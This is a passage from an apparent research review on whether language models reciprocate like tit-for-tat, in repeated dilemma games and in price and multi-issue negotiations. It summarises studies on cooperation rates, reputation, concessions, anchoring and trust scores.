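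Claude's forgiveness did not hurt it against those opponents. Gemini and the Bayesian program each grew from four copies to six, Claude grew from four to five, and GPT-4o mini fell from four to three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a gain or loss of one copy means little. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, models matched and sometimes beat the best of 240 classical strategies. Many different strategies can score well in a tournament, so such results are not evidence that the models played tit-for-tat.

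### Generous and extortionate partners

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat a generous partner differently from an extortionate one. The scripted partners cooperated with probabilities that depended on both players' last moves. The generous ones opened with cooperation, always returned the model's cooperation and forgave some defections. The extortionate ones opened with defection, never cooperated after the model had defected, and returned its cooperation only some of the time. Five small open-weight models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four such partners.

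The first column of results is the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones. The second is retaliation, *a* − *b*.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The first three are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of them clearly distinguished between the partners, but Olmo hardly did. Llama cooperated more after a defection than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and regard it as a weakness that others can exploit.

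Giving in to an extortionate partner can earn more than retaliating. The tougher of the two extortioners cooperates with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after defecting on a cooperator. Against a model that always cooperates, it cooperates in about 64% of rounds in the long run, and the model averages 1.91 points a round to the extortioner's 3.73. A model that always defects gets 1 point a round, because the extortioner then never cooperates. A tit-for-tat player would soon do just as badly, because it copies the opening defection, and once both players defect in the same round, neither cooperates again. Jung and colleagues told the models to maximise their total score, so reciprocating would have worked against their instructions.

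The reasoning models were short-sighted. In one example, Qwen3 calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability *p*, cooperating would earn an average of 3*p* in the current round and defecting 4*p* + 1, so it defected. This is correct for a single round but ignores how the partner will react. When the researchers added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones rose from 0.53 to 0.80. It kept cooperating with generous partners but still mostly stopped cooperating with extortionate ones. Maximising its long-run score would have meant cooperating more with both, so the reminder seems to have made Qwen3 more reciprocal without making it an accurate maximiser. The reminder hardly changed Llama's play.

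### The same partner or a stranger with a record

Tit-for-tat requires two players to meet again. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference meeting again makes. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player contribution game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

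In the repeated version, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, each model met a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. On the scale below, 0 is what the players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Setting | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
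| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 |
| New partners, with their records and those of their earlier partners | 0.23 |

In a single round, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, so repetition accounts for most of the cooperation in the second row. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread, the payoff under repetition rose to 0.99.

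Reputation worked less well, and more information made it worse. The models cooperated less with a stranger who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and they defected 80 to 100% of the time against a stranger who had just defected. Tewolde and colleagues also found that the models, mostly Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini, sometimes cited reciprocity in their written reasons under repetition, but not under reputation. The most common reason for cooperating was self-interest.

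Longer records may also reduce cooperation with a familiar partner. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that expanded recall erodes cooperation in repeated dilemmas, even though its prompts gave a 99% chance of another round. Longer recall would not affect a tit-for-tat player, which needs only its partner's last move. Tewolde and colleagues found that varying the visible history in the repeated prisoner's dilemma made little difference, but they tested no more than four rounds.

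### Reasoning that ends in defection

A model may recognise tit-for-tat and still respond badly to it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model over 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. They interrupted the model's written reasoning after each sentence, asked it which type of opponent it faced and what it would do, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

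| Opponent | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning seems to help against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but much of this pattern would appear if reasoning simply pushed the model towards defection whoever it faced. Defection is the best move against three of these opponents, and against grim trigger once the model has defected, while cooperation is the best move against tit-for-tat. For example, the model identified the random opponent only 26% of the time but usually made the right move, because it tended to defect when unsure.

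In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying a tit-for-tat opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. Its average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. The model could see only the previous ten rounds. If both players had defected in all of them, it could distinguish tit-for-tat from permanent defection only by cooperating and seeing how the opponent responded.

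The prompt also gave the model only a weak incentive to cooperate, because it put the chance of another round at 70%, barely above the two-thirds that Axelrod's payoffs require. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating then earns an expected 10 points, and alternating between defection and cooperation earns 9.8. But permanent defection earns only 7.3, so the model's growing tendency to defect was still a mistake. The results come from one fairly small model and may not hold for larger ones.

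Models may come closer to tit-for-tat when they work out a strategy in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models generated aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated game. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated 100% of the time with each other and 2.6% of the time with the model's aggressive strategies, which cooperated 2.5% of the time in return. For all four models, the two sides' rates in such pairings differed by 0.1 percentage points. This is consistent with the cooperative strategies cooperating first and then copying their opponents, because a copier's total number of cooperative moves can differ from its opponent's by at most one.

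### Recalling the strategy or reacting to the payoffs

Models have almost certainly trained on accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, so a model that cooperates first and retaliates may be repeating a strategy from its training text. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes this objection to experiments on coordination games. A model that recognises a game from its payoffs can reproduce published findings, and its moves alone will not show whether it reasoned its way to them. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that this is either because the game is simple or because it appears often in training text.

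As a precaution, some studies disguise the game. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided its usual wording. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to choose between blue and yellow, and Affonso used randomly assigned letters. But a model can still recognize the game from its payoffs. Tirapongprasert and colleagues named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy in their prompt, though they did call the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the model still raised the possibility of tit-for-tat by name. It then defected, so recalling the strategy is evidently not enough to make a model follow it.

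Details that don't affect the payoffs can change how models play. Someone calculating from the payoffs would ignore the wording, but *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that different descriptions of the same payoffs changed how often models cooperated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a bias towards options labelled A that remained when the order of the options changed.

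Han and colleagues' change of scale is the strictest of these tests because it multiplies every penalty by the same number and leaves the wording unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% across the ten scales, while the other models' rates each varied by 8 to 24 percentage points. On the opening move, before it had any partner behaviour to react to, Grok's rate varied by 76 points. A model calculating from the payoffs would not have changed its opening move, nor would one reciting tit-for-tat, which always opens with cooperation, so neither explanation fits Grok on its own.

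A change in the chance of another round should matter only if it crosses the threshold below which tit-for-tat is no longer a best reply to itself. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, that threshold is one half. They varied the chance from 70% to 90%, both above the threshold, and saw little effect, as the theory predicts. Payne and Alloui-Cros used Axelrod's payoffs, which put the threshold at two-thirds, and tested chances on both sides of it.

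| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini's cooperation collapsed, as the theory predicts, and Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative as matches got shorter, and its stated reasoning was sometimes that cooperating would build trust in case the game continued. It died out in that tournament, as did tit-for-tat.

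Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini was reasoning about its situation rather than retrieving a memorised answer. They point out that the two companies' models played in distinct styles, and that no published study could have told a model how to play against other language models. Gemini clearly used the number in the prompt. But game-theory textbooks teach that cooperation breaks down when few rounds are likely to remain, so Gemini could have recalled and applied that lesson. Training text probably contains both the story of tit-for-tat and the arguments for defecting, and which of these influences a model's play seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

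### From two choices to a price

The chances *a* to *d* don't show how a model would measure a price concession or how much of it the model would return. A model could score 1 for reciprocity in this game and still return only a third of each concession in bargaining, as the iron-ore buyers did.

The game also has no offers to accept, no risk of ending without a deal and no hidden limits, so it can't show how a model handles any of them.

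Affonso's results suggest that how often a model cooperates may not predict how it bargains. The same 25 models played bargaining games in which they demanded shares of a sum. When they bargained with one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less.

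## Language models making offers within one negotiation

A language model that follows tit-for-tat when haggling bases its next offer on the other side's last concession. Researchers have recorded thousands of negotiations between models but mostly measured final prices and how the two sides divided the gains, so the evidence is largely indirect. It suggests that models often concede without receiving a concession first, and sometimes hold firm after the other side concedes.

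### A camera sale, move by move

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete negotiation over a camera. GPT-4o-mini was the buyer, with a budget of $500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the seller and would accept any price above $400. The table compares each move with what absolute tit-for-tat would have required, given the earlier offers.

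| Turn | What the model did | What absolute tit-for-tat requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | opens at 550 | no rule for the first offer |
| Buyer | opens at 480 | no rule for the first offer |
| Seller | asks 515 | stay at 550 |
| Buyer | offers 475 | offer 500 (a full match would be 515, above the budget) |
| Seller | asks 500 | ask 520, or stay at 515 if offers cannot move backwards |
| Buyer | offers 450 | offer 490 |
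| Seller | refuses and stays at 500 | ask 525, or stay at 500 if offers cannot move backwards |
| Buyer | offers 480 | stay at 450 |
| Seller | accepts 480 | accept 480, since its own next price would be 470 |

After its opening offer, the buyer did the reverse of tit-for-tat on every turn. It lowered its offer after each of the seller's concessions and raised it when the seller refused to move. The seller first conceded $35, proposing to split the difference between $550 and $480, although the buyer had made only one offer and so had not yet conceded anything. The seller then conceded another $15 after the buyer lowered its offer. The seller's last two moves fit tit-for-tat if the seller is not allowed to raise its price.

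The seller came down by $70 overall, and the buyer paid its own first offer. Oh and colleagues regard the buyer's reversals as a weakness, because they send mixed signals about how much it will pay, but they don't seem to have cost it anything in this sale. A buyer that matched the seller's first concession would have gone straight to its $500 limit, and would probably have paid that. If both sides had strictly matched each other's concessions, they would have stopped at $500 and $530 without a deal, because the midpoint of their opening offers, $515, was above the buyer's limit. Yet any price from $400 to $500 would have suited both sides.

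Oh and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate odd behaviour that they saw especially in smaller models. Because the transcript covers only one sale, we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is.

### Opponents that follow a fixed program

A simulated opponent with known rules gives a better test, because the experimenter knows why it concedes. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models bargain over a price with a program that played the other side. Each model negotiated once from each of the same 1,800 starting positions. The program had a hidden limit, a level of urgency, and a stance that was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A separate language model put the program's moves into words but could not change them.

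On each turn, the program moved some share of the way from its last price to its limit. For example, a seller at 200 with a limit of 120 that moves a fifth of the way comes down to 184. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raised this share, and an aggressive stance lowered it. The formula also subtracted a term for the size of the model's recent concessions. When that term was positive, larger concessions by the model led the program to concede less, which is the reverse of reciprocity. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models would fare with a partner that reciprocates.

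Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as opening with an extreme price and holding it, opening with an extreme price and then conceding, and accepting quickly. They tested the models against six kinds of opponent, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the model's recent moves and how much their messages revealed. One of the six used hardball tactics. Styles differed much more between models than within one model across opponents, and no model switched styles. A model that matched concessions should have changed more, at least against the hardball opponent, which gave it fewer concessions to return.

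This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's offers depend more on its own habits than on its partner's moves, but it doesn't prove that models ignore concessions. Most opponent types included both stingy and generous individuals, so the averages could hide responses to particular concessions. A stricter test would compare two scripted opponents that behave identically until one stops conceding. The rules also forbade backward offers, which ruled out reversals like the camera buyer's.

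The models reacted to how the opponent talked. All 13 gained less, by 0.9% to 6.3% of the bargaining zone, when the opponent's messages gave real clues about its stance than when they gave none. The difference was statistically clear for nine. Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to models conceding too much in response to warm messages. The wording had no effect on the opponent's prices, so a strict tit-for-tat bargainer would have ignored it.

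### Knowing what the other side wants

Many negotiations cover several issues, so each side can trade something it hardly values for something it wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied whether language models make such trades. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten contract terms, including price, delivery time, type of car, colour and warranty. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

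The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition. On their scale, 0 is the worst contract the agent could sign and 1 is its ideal.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. If these averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's other main experiment, the seller did even worse than the table shows. With failed talks counted as 0, the seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 when it alone has the list, and the buyer's gain disappears.

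The models had understood the information. They wrote out their reasoning before each offer, and the researchers used another language model to extract from it what each model believed about the other side. Before any offers, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, which were its top three priorities. By the middle of the talks, over 70% of informed buyers' predictions about the seller's priorities were correct.

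Cosentino and colleagues then looked at turns on which an agent moved its offer towards what it thought the other side wanted, and checked whether the same offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. On average, the change in those terms was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. The researchers conclude that the models accommodate the other side without bargaining for anything in exchange.

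This measure doesn't directly test tit-for-tat, because an agent that matched every concession exactly would also fail it. When a seller cuts its price by 10 in return for a buyer's increase of 10, the seller's new offer contains only a loss for the seller, since the gain came in the buyer's previous offer. The measure shows whether each offer is itself a trade, but not whether it reciprocates the other side's last concession.

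The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for the type of car, interior, warranty or service, buyers got the option they wanted in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. If sellers had been trading these options for money, prices should have been higher when the seller gave up its preferred car or interior than when the buyer did. The average difference was less than $1,000. Sellers don't seem to have gained on other terms in return, since Cosentino and colleagues found that buyers had the advantage across all ten terms.

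The same model played both roles, but sellers' offers leaned towards what they thought buyers wanted, while buyers' offers leaned away from what they thought sellers wanted. This difference is also hard to reconcile with tit-for-tat, because two agents following the same matching rule should have behaved more alike. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, sellers again conceded without getting anything in return, but buyers were accommodating too, so not all language models bargain firmly as buyers.

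### Stating a trade for every concession

If models give things away because they never think of asking for something in return, an explicit reminder should help. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by making both sides fill in a template before every offer. Each agent had to name one term to concede and one to demand, then combine them in a proposal of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

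The table shows how far the deals were from the nearest efficient contract, meaning one that neither side could improve on without hurting the other.

| Condition | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| No list of priorities, no template | 0.084 | 5% |
| No list of priorities, template | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both have lists, no template | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both have lists, template | 0.058 | 20% |

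The models reached more efficient deals when they knew each other's priorities, but the template did not improve efficiency. The differences between the rows with and without it are small enough to be chance. The rise in failed talks from 13% to 20% may also be chance, because the failure rate with no lists and no template was 13% in the first experiment and 5% in this one, under the same conditions. The template also brought no clear gain in efficiency with DeepSeek-R1.

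In one exchange, the buyer offered to adjust the down payment to 15% if the seller would allow $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied that it could include some accessories, but wanted the allowance back at $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller rejected the buyer's request without responding to the down payment offer, so the two trades did not build on each other. The template made each agent balance its own offer but did not make it respond to the other side's offer, which reciprocity requires.

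### Soft sellers and firm buyers

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiating the sale of a house, and found a similar gap between the roles. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment, and each model bargained with a copy of itself 100 times.

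The researchers described each side's offers with an S-shaped curve:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*).

Here *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the distance the bargainer moves, *a* controls how suddenly it moves and *c* controls when. Most of the movement takes place within 1.32/|*a*| turns. Shah and colleagues compare this with *T*, the length of the negotiation, to get a rigidity index:

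rigidity = 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*).

The index is near 1 when a bargainer makes its concessions in one short burst and near 0 when it spreads them over the whole negotiation. Human buyers had an index of 0.64 in negotiations that averaged 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about two turns.

| Bargainers | Median price | Middle of buyer's curve | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
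|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.008 | 0.58 |

The GPT-4.1 mini buyer's index of 0.008 may reflect a firm buyer, although Shah and colleagues interpret it as a sign of over-compliance. They also describe the index as the share of turns on which a bargainer refuses to concede, which would mean this buyer almost never held firm. But its offers centred on $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and the median sale was at exactly that price, which suggests that it did hold firm. A buyer that hardly moves also produces a flat curve, and therefore a low index. If the buyer was firm, the seller made nearly all the concessions, even though both sides were the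 same model. A seller following tit-for-tat would have stopped conceding when the buyer didn't reciprocate.

The curves can't show what caused any concession. They depend only on the turn number, so they would look the same for a bargainer responding to its partner and for one conceding on a fixed schedule. Each curve also has four parameters, which the researchers had to estimate from only a few offers.

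Earlier models showed the same weakness when selling. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had models trade an object that cost the seller 40 to make and was worth 60 to the buyer. GPT-4 bought it for an average of 41. In another game, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had to agree on how to divide $100. GPT-4 proposed an even split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a muddled suggestion that broke the rules. GPT-4 pointed out the confusion and then raised its offer to $60, although GPT-3.5 had conceded nothing.

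Models can make generous offers even for a single exchange. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and custom Bayesian agents. Players held chips in two to four colours. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and either of the other two players could accept.

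People usually proposed swapping equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and more of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents revised their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal and asked for more than they gave. Other players often refused these offers, but the Bayesian agents still gained the most. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gains and people captured 59%, similar totals despite the difference in how they traded.

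This experiment provides only indirect evidence about tit-for-tat. Each accepted trade produced its payoff immediately, and Qian and colleagues did not measure whether players made generous proposals after someone else had been generous. They also never mixed people and models in one group, so it's unclear whether people would have returned the models' favours or taken advantage of the models.

### Early acceptance and the pull of the opening offer

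A bargainer that accepts too early has no chance to reciprocate. Oh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 buy various goods from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. When Claude chose its own offers, it reached a deal in 99.8% of negotiations but paid an average of only $6.10 below its budget. When a fixed schedule raised its offers steadily from half the budget to all of it, a third of the negotiations failed, but the average saving rose to $40.60, even with failed negotiations counted as zero. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the buyer, however, the same schedule led to a deal only 12% of the time, and the average saving fell from $14.40 to $6.30.

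Quick agreements leave little reciprocity to observe. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts, in which a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, with up to ten offers in all. On average, they agreed on about the third offer. When the third offer ends the talks, only the side that went first has made a second offer, so there has been at most one concession and no chance to match it. Rational players, according to game theory, would have agreed even sooner, after 1.25 offers on average.

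Liang and Xu varied how quickly a deal lost value for each side, and told both sides these rates. Among the factors varied, the rates accounted for 90% of the differences in how the two sides divided the gains. The rates represent patience, which plays this kind of role in Rubinstein's model but none in tit-for-tat. The experiment did not vary how much one side conceded, so it can't show how strongly the models would have responded to larger or smaller concessions.

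Opening offers also influence what models pay. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, the final price of a sedan closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much the two sides cared about price. When Oh and colleagues lowered the seller's opening price for a camera from $550 to $520, the average sale price fell by $12.50 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, by $14.80 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and by $5.40 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

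A final price that follows the opening offer can be consistent with tit-for-tat. If the buyer's first offer stays the same, absolute matching predicts that a $30 cut in the seller's opening price lowers the final price by $15, which is close to two of these three results. As with people, splitting the difference or anchoring could also have this effect. The pattern departs from tit-for-tat when the opening offer pulls the final price towards it whatever the two sides concede later, but final prices alone aren't enough to tell whether this happens.

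### Why a model might concede for nothing

One common explanation is that developers train models to be agreeable. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that training on human ratings can make models tell people what they want to hear, and suggest that the same tendency leads them to concede too soon. Qian and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid friction from the cooperative conversations in their training data. Agreeableness would explain why models concede too much after warm messages. It explains less well why a model holds out as the buyer while a copy of it gives way as the seller, since agreeableness should make both concede. A better test would compare one model's offers before and after this training.

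The instructions may have caused some of the concessions. Cosentino and colleagues told agents in the prompt that "Making a deal is important!" From turn 16 they urged agents to converge, and from turn 31 they told them to accept any offer above their reservation value. Because both sides had the same timetable, their concessions could match without any reciprocity. But the prompt also included an instruction not to give away things they wanted without getting something back, and agents often broke it.

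Other experiments also suggest that prompts matter, though not always in predictable ways. Oh and colleagues gave buyers a formula for scoring deals and told them to estimate the seller's costs, which raised Sonnet 4.5's average saving from $6.10 to $19.60. In Shah and colleagues' house sales, prompts that gave one or both sides a stronger or weaker bargaining position changed GPT-4.1 mini's median price by at most $3,800, while removing the description of the house and its neighbourhood changed it by $5,000 to $8,800. Some owners in *Project Deal* asked for aggressive bargaining but got no clear benefit.

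Weak arithmetic explains some mistakes, especially in older models, and an agent that misjudges the value of an offer can't match concessions reliably. The camera seller began by noting that it would sell for more than $400, but later wrote in its private reasoning that $450 was below its cost. In the supply-contract study, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

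Models can also make mistakes when the arithmetic is easy. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent groups that had to agree unanimously on a plan. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. The proposer could see everyone's payoffs. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which gave the second group less than the 42 points it would get from a failed vote, and its representative vetoed the plan.

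Of 60 such games, only 6 ended in a plan that benefited everyone. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing at random would have produced a mutually beneficial offer half the time, far more often than the unaided proposer did. In the other 54 games, the unaided proposer picked the plan best for its own group, and the group that stood to lose vetoed it every time. The proposer seems to have failed more by neglecting how others would respond than by miscalculating. Each game allowed only one offer, so the experiment can't show how a model answers a concession, but it is still relevant because reciprocity also requires attention to the other side's response.

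Some of these concessions may be sensible. In the car negotiations, failing to agree was as bad as signing the worst possible contract, so an agent near the deadline had good reason to accept almost anything. In the supply-contract study, models agreed sooner when delay was more expensive, taking 2.6 offers instead of 3.4 when the buyer's patience was lowest. A strict matcher would have ignored the cost of delay and might have earned less. These reasons don't explain Sonnet 4.5's purchases, where holding out paid much better on average, or concessions made early in a negotiation.

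### What the newest models do

Many of these results come from small or old models. The camera sale, the house sales and the chip game all used models that have since been replaced, and developers may have fixed some of the faults. The newest models in these studies are the ones Zhang and colleagues tested against their program, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these now have successors too. The table gives the average share of the bargaining zone each model captured, counting failed talks as zero.

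| Negotiator | Share of the bargaining zone | Deals reached when one was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19% | 52.2% |
| Program that concedes 30% of the distance to its limit each turn | 39% | 99.9% |

The newer models captured more than half of the gains, did much better than a program that conceded steadily, and never agreed to a price when no price suited both sides. GPT-4o mini did worse than this program, which supports the objection that results from small models may not apply to larger ones.

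The newer models could also use some kinds of information that older ones could not. When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 the opponent's actual limit, urgency and stance, it improved enough to exceed the researchers' estimate of the best possible play. The same information hardly helped GPT-4o mini. But Opus 4.7 barely improved when they gave it only accurate probabilities for these facts. The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had a harder task, because a seller cannot work out from a ranked list of priorities how much the buyer will concede.

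Greater skill has not made the models behave more like matchers. The newest models also keep their own style against every kind of opponent. Liang and Xu found similar differences between companies when each model bargained with a copy of itself. Under the same prompts, buyers captured an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' strongest models, despite being highly capable in other respects.

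## Series of deals, and agents told to play tit-for-tat

A negotiator who will meet the same partner again can repay a concession in the next deal. Language models cooperated far more in CoopEval's games when they met the same partner again, but those games involved no bargaining. Two studies from 2026 put agents through a series of negotiations to see what they carried over from one to the next. Two others gave agents a tit-for-tat strategy, one as an instruction and the other as code.

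### Trust carried from one deal to the next

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had the same five agents negotiate twenty projects in a row. Each agent represented an organisation, such as a company or a couriers' guild, and had private priorities. The agents took turns proposing a package that covered five issues, and a package passed if it got four of the five votes. If none passed within 15 rounds, the talks failed. One agent's secret goal was to make them fail. The other four could always pass a package that suited them all, but only if they all voted for it.

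The agents could not see transcripts of earlier negotiations. After each one, they gave every other party a trust score from 0 to 1, and only these scores carried over. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of scoring. In the first, an agent counted a party's good and bad acts, and a formula turned the running totals, *p* and *n*, into a score of (*p* + 1)/(*p* + *n* + 2). In the second, the agent rated each party on five fixed measures, such as how often its vote had sunk a proposal. In the third, the agent chose its own criteria. The second and third methods updated trust like this:

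new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating for the latest negotiation.

Tit-for-tat would give the latest negotiation all the weight, but under this formula a party with a trust score of 0.9 falls only to 0.63 after the worst rating, and to 0.44 after a second. Sarker and colleagues count scores above 0.55 as high trust and below 0.45 as low, so a well-trusted party has to behave badly twice before others distrust it.

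The agents soon identified the saboteur. In the main setting, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. When they chose their own criteria, they put 73 to 77% of the weight on willingness to compromise and consistency with stated priorities, and at most 3.3% on obstruction. Past compromises therefore earned trust, but so did consistency, which a firm bargainer can show without giving anything up. The compromises did not have to benefit the agent doing the scoring, so in this respect trust was more like a general reputation than tit-for-tat between two partners.

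When an offer was better for them than no deal, agents accepted it 46 to 58% of the time when they trusted the proposer and 19 to 42% of the time when they distrusted it. Distrusted parties may have made worse offers, but the agents' private reasoning suggests that trust scores also affected their votes. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed the proposer's credibility in more than 90% of its votes when it had trust scores and in about 2% when it did not. Refusing the saboteur's offers was a poor way to retaliate, because the saboteur wanted the negotiation to fail.

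The scores also changed proposals. Without them, at most 13% of the proposals the researchers classified were designed to pass without the saboteur's vote. The share was 19–37% with the scores and 41–52% when the prompt also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes.

These changes did not always lead to more deals. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement when agents chose their own criteria for trust. Two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers in one setting, and only one was in the other. Hard bargainers held out for more than the minimum they could accept.

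| What the agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Scores only | 46.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Scores and guidance | 53.5 | 68.5 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| Guidance, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Guidance, with random scores | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

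Scores alone did not produce a statistically clear improvement under any of the three scoring methods. Guidance helped Grok in both settings, but only when the scores reflected how the parties had behaved. To check whether guidance helped only by producing better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method.

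In many of the failed negotiations, a hard bargainer rejected an offer that suited all four honest agents. The saboteur also voted no, so the proposal fell one vote short. This happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores in the main setting, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it realised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote would decide the result. A proposer's good record did not help in such cases, because the hard bargainer was still waiting for a better offer.

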